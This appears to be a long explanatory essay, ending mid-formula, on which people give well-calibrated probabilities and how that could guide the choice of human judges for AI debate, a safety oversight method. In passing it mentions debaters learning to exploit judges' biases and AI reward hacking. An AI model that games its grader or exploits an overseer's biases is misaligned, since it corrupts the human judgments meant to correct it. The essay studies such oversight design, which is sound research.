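# Which people give well-calibrated probabilities: numeracy, thinking style, intelligence and track record, and what they offer for choosing judges of AI debate

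## Calibration, and why debate between AI systems needs judges who have it

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the claims turn out to be true. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Psychologists have studied calibration since the 1970s, mostly with quiz questions and forecasts, and they usually find that people are overconfident, meaning they are right less often than they expect to be. Some people also give much better probabilities than others, and the large forecasting tournaments of the 2010s gave researchers the data to study who does well.

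Knowing in advance who gives well-calibrated probabilities would help researchers choose human judges for debate, a proposal in AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm). Debate would train powerful AI systems on the judges' rulings about small disputed claims. Researchers can use four signs to predict who will judge well: numeracy (ease with numbers, proportions and probabilities), fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge), actively open-minded thinking (the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and weighing it fairly) and a person's record on earlier forecasts.

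### Debate in outline

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training reinforces what the winner did. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives the example of a travel assistant asked where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge may have no idea which is better. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has nothing to add and loses. The judge only had to weigh each point once a debater had raised it, and didn't need to know about the passport problem or its solution beforehand.

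Debate rests on the hope that lying is a losing strategy between two well-matched debaters, because the opponent can find the flaw and show it to the judge, so much depends on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats debate as an amplifier: a judge who gives up a bias once it is exposed ends up reasoning better than before, while one who accepts whatever flatters the bias ends up reasoning worse, because debaters learn to supply it. The paper also offers the intuition that debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability, but nobody knows where such a threshold would lie.

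On harder questions, the debaters break an argument into smaller claims, and the human rules on only a few of them. Some of these claims have no clear yes-or-no answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Sensible people will disagree about what counts as clear, so a debater who wants to drop a study must state how likely a human is to see the flaw, for example three in four. If the other debater challenges that step, the question goes to human raters. The first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise loses.

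In that design the probability describes a group of raters, each of whom answers yes or no. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which one AI system assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims, and human judgment is used only in the last round, to check the final probability. So neither protocol, as written, requires any one person to state a probability.

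It is still useful to ask raters for probabilities, because yes-or-no answers can hide their doubt. Suppose a hundred raters each think there is a 55% chance that the caffeine study has the flaw. Asked for a yes or no, they all say yes, and the debater who claimed near-certainty is rewarded. If they had given probabilities, the training signal would have reflected their doubt. (If raters differ in their leanings, counting votes recovers some of that doubt, but it takes many raters per subclaim.) Probabilities only help, though, if raters who say 55% are right about 55% of the time.

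Ordinary judges have plenty of room for improvement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Judges chose which of two statements about a little-known technology was true, then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

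An AI model could judge debates instead of a person. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses an AI judge during debater training, and Carro and colleagues credit the paper with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, which means gaming the grader. But in Carro and colleagues' own experiments, AI judges weaker than the debaters mostly gained nothing comparable from debate, and some got worse. There is therefore still a case for using human judges, and good ones still have to be found.

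*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggested that researchers might be able to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the "superforecasters", amateurs who out-predicted their peers and many professionals in a tournament on world events. The paper cautioned that it is not obvious that any filter separates good judges from bad, and that a filter could introduce its own bias into the choice of judges. To find out whether anyone can tell in advance who will give good probabilities on contested subclaims, we first need to define "good" precisely.

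### Three judges, ten claims

Suppose three judges assess the same ten claims, six of which are true. Judge A gives every claim a 60% probability of being true. Judge B gives 80% to five claims, four of which are true, and 40% to the other five, two of which are true. Judge C sorts the claims into the same two groups as B but gives more extreme probabilities, 100% for the first group and 20% for the second.

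The usual way to score them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a judge who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Judge A has six gaps of 0.4 and four of 0.6, so:

A: (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24

B: (4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.20

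C: (4 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.24

B comes out ahead, and A and C tie. Yet A and C are very different judges.

You can check someone's calibration by grouping the claims they gave the same probability and counting how many were true. When A said 60%, six in ten claims were true, which is perfect calibration. B is also perfectly calibrated in both groups. C is off by 20 percentage points in each group, because only 80% of the claims C called certain were true, and 40% of the claims C put at 20% were true.

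C's error is overconfidence, meaning average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are correct, when that difference is positive. Some care is needed here, because a judge who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true is 80% confident that it is false. C is therefore 100% confident on five claims, with four right, and 80% confident on the other five, with three right. That makes an average confidence of 90% against 70% correct, so C is overconfident by 20 points. (Averaging C's raw probabilities would have hidden this completely. They come to 60%, exactly the share of claims that were true.)

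Unlike A, B and C have resolution, the ability to separate true claims from false ones. Their first group was mostly true and their second mostly false. A pool of judges like A would be perfectly calibrated but useless in a debate, because they would answer 60% whichever debater was telling the truth.

The three ideas fit together exactly. Take calibration error as the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of those claims that were true. Take resolution as the average squared gap between that share and the overall share of true claims, here 60%. Then:

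Brier score = difficulty + calibration error − resolution

Difficulty depends only on the share of claims that are true. If six out of ten are true, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| Judge | Difficulty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | none |
| B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | none |
| C | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 20 points |

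C's overconfidence cancels out C's skill at sorting, but no one could tell this from the two scores of 0.24 alone. An accuracy score does not measure calibration, so a trait that predicts good Brier scores may predict only resolution.

This confusion also appears in research on AI debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge true-or-false claims about COVID-19, either after a debate between two AI systems or after talking to a single AI adviser who argued for an assigned side. The Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser, and the researchers read the lower score as better calibration. But judges were also right more often after debate, 70.1% of the time against 60.0%. If the score compared each judge's confidence with whether the answer was right, the difference in accuracy alone accounts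 for about 0.03 of the 0.104 gap (0.60 × 0.40 less 0.70 × 0.30). The rest is a mixture of calibration and resolution, which can't be separated using the two scores alone. The paper's calibration plot is better evidence of calibration. It shows that judges were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when they reported more than 80% confidence.

In their study, judges picked an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and some gave ratings of 40 or less. Such ratings make no sense as probabilities on a true-or-false question, since anyone less than 50% sure of one answer should switch to the other. Carro and colleagues used a similar scale, running from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Ratings like these show which judges feel more confident than others, but they may not be usable as probabilities.

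Ten claims are also far too few to measure a person's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives five claims an 80% chance each, exactly four will come true only about 41% of the time. Measuring calibration takes many judgments per person, which is one reason the tournaments matter so much.

### Reading a correlation

Tournament researchers mostly report correlations between a trait and accuracy, which run from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing someone's test score doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of their accuracy, and at −1 or 1 the prediction is exact. Lower Brier scores are better, so a helpful trait has a *negative* correlation with them. For example, if numeracy helps, Brier scores tend to fall as numeracy rises.

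Squaring the correlation gives the "variance explained". People's accuracy scores spread out around the average, variance is a measure of that spread, and the squared correlation is the share of it that a straight-line prediction from the trait would account for. A correlation of 0.2 in either direction explains 4%, and one of 0.5 explains 25%. (Explained here is a statistical word. It doesn't mean caused.)

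These percentages can make a trait seem less useful than it is. If the trait and accuracy both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.2, someone in the top half on the trait has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 67%. Such a trait is useful for choosing a large pool of judges, but it is weak evidence about any particular person.

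### The two tournament programmes

Most of the evidence comes from two programmes, both funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. In the first, from 2011 to 2015, IARPA funded five university groups to forecast the kind of events that intelligence analysts worry about, using any methods they chose. The most accurate group by Brier score would win. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that their own team, the Good Judgment Project, won in each of the four years with forecasts from volunteers.

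*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, gives the fullest description of those volunteers. It covers the first two years and analyses more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. The team recruited through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations and science blogs, and required participants to have at least a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. The participants were 83% male and 76% American, with an average age of 36. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short word problems with tempting wrong answers, they scored about as well as students at MIT. Correlations tend to be smaller in a group this select, because few of its members score low on any measure.

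IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of that January. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they wanted until a question closed. They picked which questions to answer, and answered 121 each on average. Their pay didn't depend on accuracy. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, plus $100 for returning, though leaderboards gave the best forecasters some public credit. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups, with or without training in probability. The analysis leaves out the top 2% of forecasters, whom the project had moved into elite teams after the first year, but adding them back did not change the results.

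The Good Judgment Project used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to something that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, compared with 0.0625 in the single-gap version. On this scale, judges A, B and C would score 0.48, 0.40 and 0.48. Because people who chose easy questions would look more skilled than they were, Mellers and colleagues compared each person with others who had answered the same question.

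IARPA's second programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, ran for two seasons, in 2018 and 2019. Three research groups had to combine human forecasts with machine models. The programme assigned forecasters to the groups at random, so no group could win by recruiting better people. The evidence on individual forecasters comes from one group, SAGE. In the first season 1,939 unpaid volunteers took its entry tests, but only 559 made forecasts, and the analysis covers the 326 who made at least five. They had 188 questions to choose from and answered 14 each on average.

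For the second season, SAGE hired 547 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and required at least five forecasts in each weekly session. They each answered about 55 of the 398 questions. Only 11% had a bachelor's degree, and 42% were women, compared with 15% of the active volunteers the year before. If a trait predicts accuracy in both seasons, the link is probably not limited to educated hobbyists who like geopolitics.

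SAGE also scored forecasts on the 0-to-2 scale, but for questions whose answers have an order, such as ranges for the price of gold, it penalized probability placed on a range next to the right one less than probability placed far away. Its researchers then converted the scores so that higher meant better. A helpful trait therefore correlates positively with accuracy scores in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and negatively in the Good Judgment Project analysis, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing the two.

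Both programmes mainly measured accuracy, which combines calibration and resolution. SAGE did collect one direct measure of overconfidence. Before forecasting began, its volunteers marked 50 statements about current world politics as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers subtracted the share correct from the average confidence. The paid workers in the second season took a 15-statement version, and both groups answered without anyone arguing with them.

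## Is calibration a stable property of a person?

Screening judges for calibration is useful only if people who do well on the screening test are also well calibrated on the claims they judge later. Studies that give the same people several tasks mostly find that calibration on one task partly predicts calibration on another, often with correlations between about 0.2 and 0.5. It is harder to tell how much of this relationship comes from self-knowledge, because how overconfident a person looks depends heavily on how difficult the questions are.

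### The hard-easy effect

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to the problem in their 1977 paper *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?*, using general knowledge questions with two possible answers. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) recount in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they got more than that. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

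Suppose someone gets 60% of a hard set of questions right and reports an average confidence of 75%. They look overconfident by 15 points. On an easy set, the same person gets 90% right and reports 85%, so they now look underconfident by 5 points. Their confidence rose by only 10 points while their accuracy rose by 30.

The same task can lead people to overestimate or underestimate their performance, depending on how strictly it is scored. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, asked people to guess the weights of ten strangers from photographs and then to estimate how many guesses they had got right. A guess counted as right if it was within 3 pounds of the true weight for one group, and within 40 pounds for the other. On average, the 3-pound group overestimated its score by 1.3 points out of ten, and the 40-pound group underestimated its score by 1.9. Prims and Moore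 argue that this happens because people know only roughly how well they did. Someone who got nearly everything right has much more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true for someone who got nearly everything wrong.

Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the effect comes from how it is measured. On a question with two answers, the lowest sensible confidence is 50%, so a person who gets half the questions right can't look underconfident. A person who gets them all right can't look overconfident. If people use the scale at all carelessly, their errors near each end can only go one way.

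Subtracting accuracy from confidence also creates a distortion. Suppose four people would each get 75% right in the long run and each report 75% confidence, so all four are perfectly calibrated. On a short quiz, luck gives two of them 80% and the other two 70%. The lucky pair look underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky pair look overconfident by 5, so the data show a perfect hard-easy effect even though none of the four is biased.

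Juslin and colleagues reanalyzed data from 17 sets of questions from their own laboratory to see how much these two distortions matter. In the raw data, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in the share correct. After they corrected for both distortions, it fell by only 2 points, which was within the margin of error of zero.

Overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from ordinary quizzes with 35 from quizzes whose questions were a random sample of a natural set, such as all the world's countries. Average confidence was 73% in both, but people got 64% right on the ordinary quizzes and 72% on the random ones, so they were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively. The researchers think that quiz writers favor surprising facts, which mislead people whose rules of thumb work well enough in daily life.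 The random quizzes were also easier, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among quizzes where people got about 65% right, overconfidence was still 10 points on the ordinary ones and 5 points on the random ones.

So a person's calibration score depends partly on how the quiz writer chose the questions. This is a problem for debate, because judges see the claims that debaters contest, which are not a random sample.

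### How knowledge can pass for self-knowledge

The hard-easy effect can make knowledgeable people look better calibrated than they are. Suppose a novice and an expert both take a hard quiz and then an easy one. They turn knowledge into confidence in the same way, with confidence rising one point for every three points of accuracy, as in the example above.

| | Share correct | Average confidence | Apparent overconfidence |
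|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, hard quiz | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Expert, hard quiz | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Novice, easy quiz | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Expert, easy quiz | 95% | 87% | −8 points |

On the hard quiz, the expert seems to have excellent self-knowledge and the novice very little, but on the easy quiz the novice seems to have more. Neither has more insight than the other, so a recruiter who used only the hard quiz would have hired the expert for an advantage in self-knowledge that doesn't exist.

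Real experts seem to show a similar pattern. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, found that experts in fields including climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident than non-experts overall. According to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, this could be explained by the experts getting more answers right. The experts' resolution was as low as that of non-experts, and when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong. A judge like that would be most dangerous on claims where a debater had misled them.

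Researchers have several ways to keep differences in knowledge out of the comparison. They can match the difficulty of the tests, or adjust statistically for the share of questions each person got right. They can measure accuracy on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half, so that one lucky streak doesn't affect both measures. They can also set a task at which nobody has any real skill. Many studies do none of these things, which makes their results harder to interpret.

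### Confidence as a trait

The best evidence for a stable trait concerns confidence rather than calibration. The psychologist Lazar Stankov and colleagues have long studied ability tests in which people rate, after each item, how sure they are that their answer is correct. People who give high ratings on one kind of test tend to give high ratings on others. Stankov thinks the ratings reflect a habitual way of judging one's own performance.

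Burns, Burns and Ward (2016), in *Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?*, checked this with 153 adults aged 30 or under and 91 aged 65 or over. Everyone took two tests of fluid intelligence and one of acquired knowledge, and rated their confidence after each item. The ratings correlated closely enough for the researchers to identify a general confidence factor in both age groups. Answers to questionnaires about self-confidence formed a separate factor, which was only modestly related to the first and more closely related to personality. Asking potential judges whether they are confident people would therefore be a poor substitute for having them rate their confidence in specific answers.

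A person's confidence can be stable without their calibration being stable. Burns and colleagues note that researchers look for the trait in raw confidence ratings because calibration scores are too unreliable for this analysis. They infer that calibration should be fairly stable too, since people carry their habits of confidence from task to task, but this follows only if accuracy also stays much the same. A person who always reports 75% confidence is overconfident by 15 points on a quiz where they get 60% right, and underconfident by 15 points on one where they get 90% right.

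The habit can still help rank people. If everyone takes the same tests and has roughly the same knowledge, the most confident person will be the most overconfident each time. Judges who know different amounts about different subjects won't meet that condition.

### Calibration from one task to the next

Dentakos (2019), in *Do You Know What You Don't Know?*, compared calibration scores directly. 136 undergraduates took three tests, on general knowledge, financial calculation and probability calculation. Each question had four possible answers, and the students rated their confidence from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. Dentakos piloted the questions to keep the tests similarly difficult. On average, students got 60% right and were 74% confident, almost the same figures as for the hard quiz in the example above.

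Dentakos measured calibration as the gap, in either direction, between a student's average confidence and the share of questions they answered correctly. Students with a small gap on one test tended to have a small gap on the others. The correlation between gaps was 0.49 for finance and probability, 0.34 for general knowledge and finance, and 0.22 for general knowledge and probability. At a correlation of 0.34, a student in the better-calibrated half on one test has about a 61% chance of being in the better-calibrated half on the other.

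These correlations don't control for ability, which could explain some of them. Within each test, students who got more right were also better calibrated, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.62. If the same students do well on every test, this alone would make calibration seem to carry over. Calibration correlated with the share correct at 0.52 in finance and 0.50 in probability. By a rough calculation, even if the students had ranked in exactly the same order on both tests, ability would produce a correlation of only about 0.26 (0.52 × 0.50) between their calibration scores, well short of the observed 0.49. For general knowledge and probability, ability could produce a correlation of up to 0.31, more than the 0.22 that Dentakos found. So some calibration seems to carry over between the two calculation tests beyond what ability explains, but there may be no such carry-over between general knowledge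 and probability.

Resolution showed no sign of carrying over between tests, with correlations of −0.17, 0.08 and 0.16, none distinguishable from zero. Short tests measure resolution poorly, so they could have missed a weak link. Still, screening people for how well they tell their right answers from their wrong ones in one field may reveal little about how well they would do it in another. This is a serious problem for choosing debate judges, because judges like A are of no use in debate.

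Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, tried to measure overconfidence separately from ability. In their task, participants see a distorted image for a fraction of a second and choose which of two things it showed, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. After ten images, they estimate how many they got right beyond the five they could expect from guessing. Participants got about six out of ten right on average, but those who gave high estimates did no better than those who gave low ones. A high estimate therefore reflects confidence with no basis in performance.

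In their first study, 323 people did this task, a numeracy test and the Cognitive Reflection Test, and estimated their scores on each. Overconfidence on the three tasks correlated at between 0.14 and 0.32. Binnendyk and Pennycook acknowledge that these correlations are far lower than they would expect if all three tasks measured a single trait. Earlier work they review found somewhat higher correlations, including 0.18 to 0.39 across three kinds of task and 0.22 to 0.59 across different forms of overconfidence. Critics such as Don Moore and Amelia Dev doubt that there is a general trait, because researchers have mostly documented overconfidence on particular measures in particular settings.

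Overconfidence scores are unstable even on the same kind of test. Binnendyk and Pennycook invited people back after 15 days and gave them new items. Overconfidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated at 0.36 to 0.42 with the earlier score, and overconfidence on the numeracy test at only 0.18 to 0.37. Scores this unstable can't correlate strongly with scores from a different test. Raw confidence was much steadier. In the image task, the estimates correlated at about 0.54 across the two sessions, and when people rated their confidence after every image, the average rating correlated at 0.77.

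The image task may therefore be a better way to spot people who feel sure without reason. Those who gave high estimates were also somewhat worse at telling true news headlines from false ones, with a correlation of −0.28. But the task can't identify good calibration, because people score well on it simply by having low confidence. Someone who doubts everything would do very well on it, but would give probabilities near 50% to claims they had good grounds to believe. The task might also measure confidence in one's eyesight as much as confidence in general.

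Forecasting experts are rather more consistent. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported a correlation of 0.39 between experts' calibration on questions inside and outside their specialty, and of 0.53 between their calibration on short-term and long-term questions. One reason may be that the task stayed the same while the subject or time span changed, so the experts used probabilities in the same way throughout. These correlations explain 15% and 28% of the variance, which is enough to help in choosing a group but not to reliably predict how well calibrated any one expert will be.

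Calibration also responds to practice, so an initial score may not last. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, with detailed feedback. The participants' calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A judge who fails a calibration test might therefore need only an hour or two of practice, but the practice would have to resemble the judging task.

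### Calibration quizzes and impossible questions

A recruiter who wants something quicker than a forecasting record could try a short quiz. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, list quiz calibration among more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill. SAGE used this method with its volunteers.

Overconfidence on a political knowledge quiz correlated only weakly with forecasting error, at about 0.15. It explains 2% of the variance in that error, and someone in the less overconfident half on the quiz has about a 55% chance of being in the more accurate half at forecasting.

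Luck is one reason for such a low figure. If a perfectly calibrated person is 70% sure of every answer on a 15-statement quiz, like the one SAGE gave its paid workers, the share they get right will typically differ from 70% by about 12 points. On the 50-statement version it will differ by 6 or 7 points. The typical spread between students in Dentakos's study was only 14 or 15 points, and some of that was also luck. So a 15-statement quiz can make a well-calibrated person look nearly as overconfident as someone who really is overconfident.

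A longer quiz would help only up to a point. Suppose repeat scores on a quiz correlate at 0.3, roughly what Binnendyk and Pennycook found for numeracy, and repeat measures of forecasting error correlate at 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.15 between the two would then imply a true correlation of about 0.33. Making the quiz five times as long would raise the observed correlation only to about 0.23.

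A quiz also differs from a forecasting tournament in that people take it in one sitting and judge how sure they are of what they remember. Tournament forecasters could look things up, think for days and revise their probabilities for months, so effort and judgment about evidence mattered too. Forecasting error combines calibration with resolution, and in Dentakos's data resolution didn't carry over between tasks. A quiz might therefore predict forecasters' calibration better than it predicts their error, but a correlation with error can't show whether it does.

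Another approach is to ask questions that have no correct answer and let people skip them. People who know the limits of their knowledge should skip more of these questions than people who bluff. As in the image task, a confident response has nothing to support it. This approach also avoids the hard-easy effect, since no one can do better by knowing more.

Stephen Bennett and Mark Steyvers (2022) found that the rate at which people skipped impossible questions correlated with their accuracy with a magnitude of 0.46, about three times that of the correlation for the political quiz. But in the data for the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which takes about an hour and is meant to identify accurate forecasters, neither impossible questions nor general-knowledge calibration added much information.

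Both findings could be right, because a test can predict accuracy well on its own and still add little to other tests. Suppose scores on impossible questions correlate with accuracy at 0.46, scores on a reasoning test correlate with it at 0.5, and the two sets of scores correlate with each other at 0.7. The reasoning test alone explains 25% of the variance in accuracy, and adding the impossible questions raises this only to about 27%, because people who notice that a question has no answer are mostly the same people who reason well. The Forecasting Proficiency Test includes reasoning tasks, so it may already capture most of what impossible questions can measure.

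Differences between the samples or in how people approached the task could also have contributed. Skipping a question means something different when wrong answers are penalized than when they aren't, and people who have learned that some questions are impossible may start to look for them. A recruiter who used the task to screen judges would face this second problem once candidates heard about the impossible questions.

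## Numeracy

Short calibration quizzes are noisy, so a recruiter might look instead for an easier-to-measure trait that tends to accompany good calibration. Numeracy is an obvious candidate because judges state probabilities as numbers. The most direct study found that more numerate people were better calibrated, even among people with similar intelligence test scores. In the forecasting tournaments, which mainly measured overall accuracy, numeracy was a much weaker predictor of performance.

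### Testing numeracy

Numeracy is ease with numbers, proportions and probabilities, and it doesn't require advanced mathematics. In one common test question, people have to convert "1 in 1,000" to a percentage, and many adults get it wrong.

Objective tests set problems like that one, while self-rating scales ask people how good they think they are at tasks such as working with fractions. The two kinds of score can differ widely. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* (Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero, 2014) describes a study in which 70% of people called themselves good with numbers, but only 2% of that group answered three numeracy questions correctly.

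Self-ratings may also pick out confident people rather than capable ones. Sidi, Morsanyi and Ackerman (2026), in *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, asked 209 people to work out the digit for a single cell in sudoku puzzles, and gave another 200 the same puzzles with letters instead of digits. With digits, people who rated themselves as more numerate solved more puzzles and felt more confident. With letters, they still felt more confident but solved no more than anyone else, once the researchers allowed for anxiety, age and gender. Self-rated numeracy did not predict overconfidence in either version. A recruiter would do better to test people with actual problems than to ask them how numerate they are.

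Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, designed the Berlin Numeracy Test because older tests were too easy for educated people. In their sample, mostly current and former students in Berlin, the average score on a widely used 11-question test was 88%. The Berlin test has four questions, and in the computer version each person answers two or three of them. Everyone starts with the same question, then gets a harder one after a right answer or an easier one after a wrong answer. The test takes less than three minutes and sorts people into four groups, which should be about equal in size among educated adults.

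The hardest questions are like this one. A courier sends 20% of its parcels by sea and the rest by air. A sea parcel has a 30% chance of arriving late, and an air parcel has a 5% chance. If a parcel arrives late, what is the probability that it went by sea?

The easiest way to solve it is to imagine 1,000 parcels:

1. 200 go by sea and 800 go by air.
2. 30% of the 200 sea parcels are late, which makes 60.
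3. 5% of the 800 air parcels are late, which makes 40.
4. Of the 100 late parcels, 60 went by sea, so the answer is 60%.

People may wrongly answer 30%, which is the chance that a sea parcel is late, rather than the chance that a late parcel went by sea. Debate judges can make the same mistake. If a debater points out that some evidence is common when a claim is true, the judge also needs to ask how common it would be if the claim were false.

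Scores on the computer version of the test correlate at 0.48 with scores on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test of fluid intelligence, and at 0.51 with the Cognitive Reflection Test. If a study finds that numerate people are better calibrated but doesn't control for general reasoning ability, that ability may explain the result.

### A direct test of calibration

Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, did control for it. They invited 2,000 randomly chosen residents of Uppsala, Sweden, leaving out areas where mostly students live, and 213 people aged 20 to 60 took part. Women were overrepresented, at 62%, but the group was close to the Swedish population in education and income. The participants were therefore far more typical of ordinary adults than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project.

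The participants judged 100 statements about countries, such as "France has a larger area than Costa Rica." They marked each statement true or false and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten. The researchers told them that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. The researchers drew the statements at random from a database of countries, which kept out the surprising facts that quiz writers like. On average, people got 67% right and were 70% confident, so they were overconfident by only 3 points.

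Each person's numeracy score was the average of three measures: the Berlin test, an older objective test and a self-rating scale. The researchers then tested how well numeracy predicted calibration, controlling for age, gender, score on Raven's matrices and share of statements judged correctly. The last control deals with much of the problem that people who know more can seem better at judging how much they know.

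| Outcome | Correlation with numeracy | Effect of numeracy after controls (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Overconfidence | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Resolution | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The β in the last column is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in numeracy. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.) For overconfidence, one standard deviation was 9 points, so a β of −0.21 means that people one standard deviation higher in numeracy were about 2 points less overconfident on average. This difference is small, but there was little overconfidence to begin with. After the controls, the less numerate half of the sample was still clearly overconfident, while the more numerate half was not measurably so.

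Fluid intelligence was a weaker predictor than numeracy, with a β of −0.14 for both overconfidence and calibration error, and only the result for overconfidence was statistically significant. A recruiter who wants well-calibrated people might learn more from a three-minute numeracy test than from a longer intelligence test, although Winman and colleagues measured intelligence with only part of Raven's matrices and a 15-minute limit.

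The finding on resolution is weaker, because it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043) and all the predictors together explained only 4% of the differences in resolution between people. So there is decent evidence that numerate people state probabilities that better match how often they are right, but only weak evidence that they are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

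Winman and colleagues also tested the approximate number sense, an inborn ability to compare quantities without counting. Participants saw a mix of blue and yellow dots for a fifth of a second and said which color had more dots. Their accuracy was not significantly related to their calibration error, overconfidence or resolution, so numerate people's advantage on these measures seems to come from something they learned.

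### Confidence among Dutch newspaper readers

The Uppsala sample was small, and few of its members were as educated as the people a lab might hire to judge debates. Ghazal and colleagues studied 5,408 people in the Netherlands. Of these, 3,990 followed a link in a newspaper article about statistics and 1,418 came through a national numeracy survey. In the newspaper group, 72% had a degree and 61% answered every Berlin question correctly.

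Participants read about an invented drug trial in which 80 of 800 people died without the drug and 16 of 100 died with it. The death rate was 10% without the drug and 16% with it, so the drug wasn't helpful, but anyone who compared only the 80 deaths with the 16 would have thought it was. Participants rated how helpful the drug was and then how confident they were in that rating, both from 1 to 7. In the newspaper group, the share of people who were overconfident fell from 27% at the lowest level of numeracy to 8% at the highest, and in the survey group it fell from 29% to 16%.

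Ghazal and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but they collected only one judgment per person and no probabilities. More numerate people also judged the drug more accurately (correlations of 0.21 and 0.22 in the two groups), which alone could make them look less overconfident.

A fairer test of self-knowledge is how closely confidence tracked accuracy among people with similar numeracy. In the newspaper group, confidence explained 3% of the variance in accuracy at the lowest level of numeracy and 8% at the highest. In the survey group, the figure rose from 4% to 14% at the third level, then fell back to 4% at the highest. These results don't clearly show that the most numerate people were best at knowing when they were right.

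The researchers also tried to find out why numerate people did better. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. One possible reason was deliberation, which they measured by how long people spent on a page with three financial choices, such as whether to take 3,400 this month or 3,800 next month. In the newspaper group, numerate people spent slightly longer on the page, and people who spent longer made slightly better choices. The effect through deliberation was statistically significant in such a large sample, but it accounted for less than 5% of the link between numeracy and good choices. In the survey group it wasn't significant.

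The other candidate was how well people evaluated their own judgments. Confidence partly mediated the link between numeracy and accuracy on the drug question in both groups. But participants reported their confidence after judging the drug, so it may have reflected the quality of their judgment without improving it.

### Why numeracy might help

The simplest explanation is that numerate people use the probability scale more evenly. To many people, the step from 99% to 100% feels much bigger than the step from 50% to 51%. Winman and colleagues describe this with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

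felt odds = (stated odds)^k

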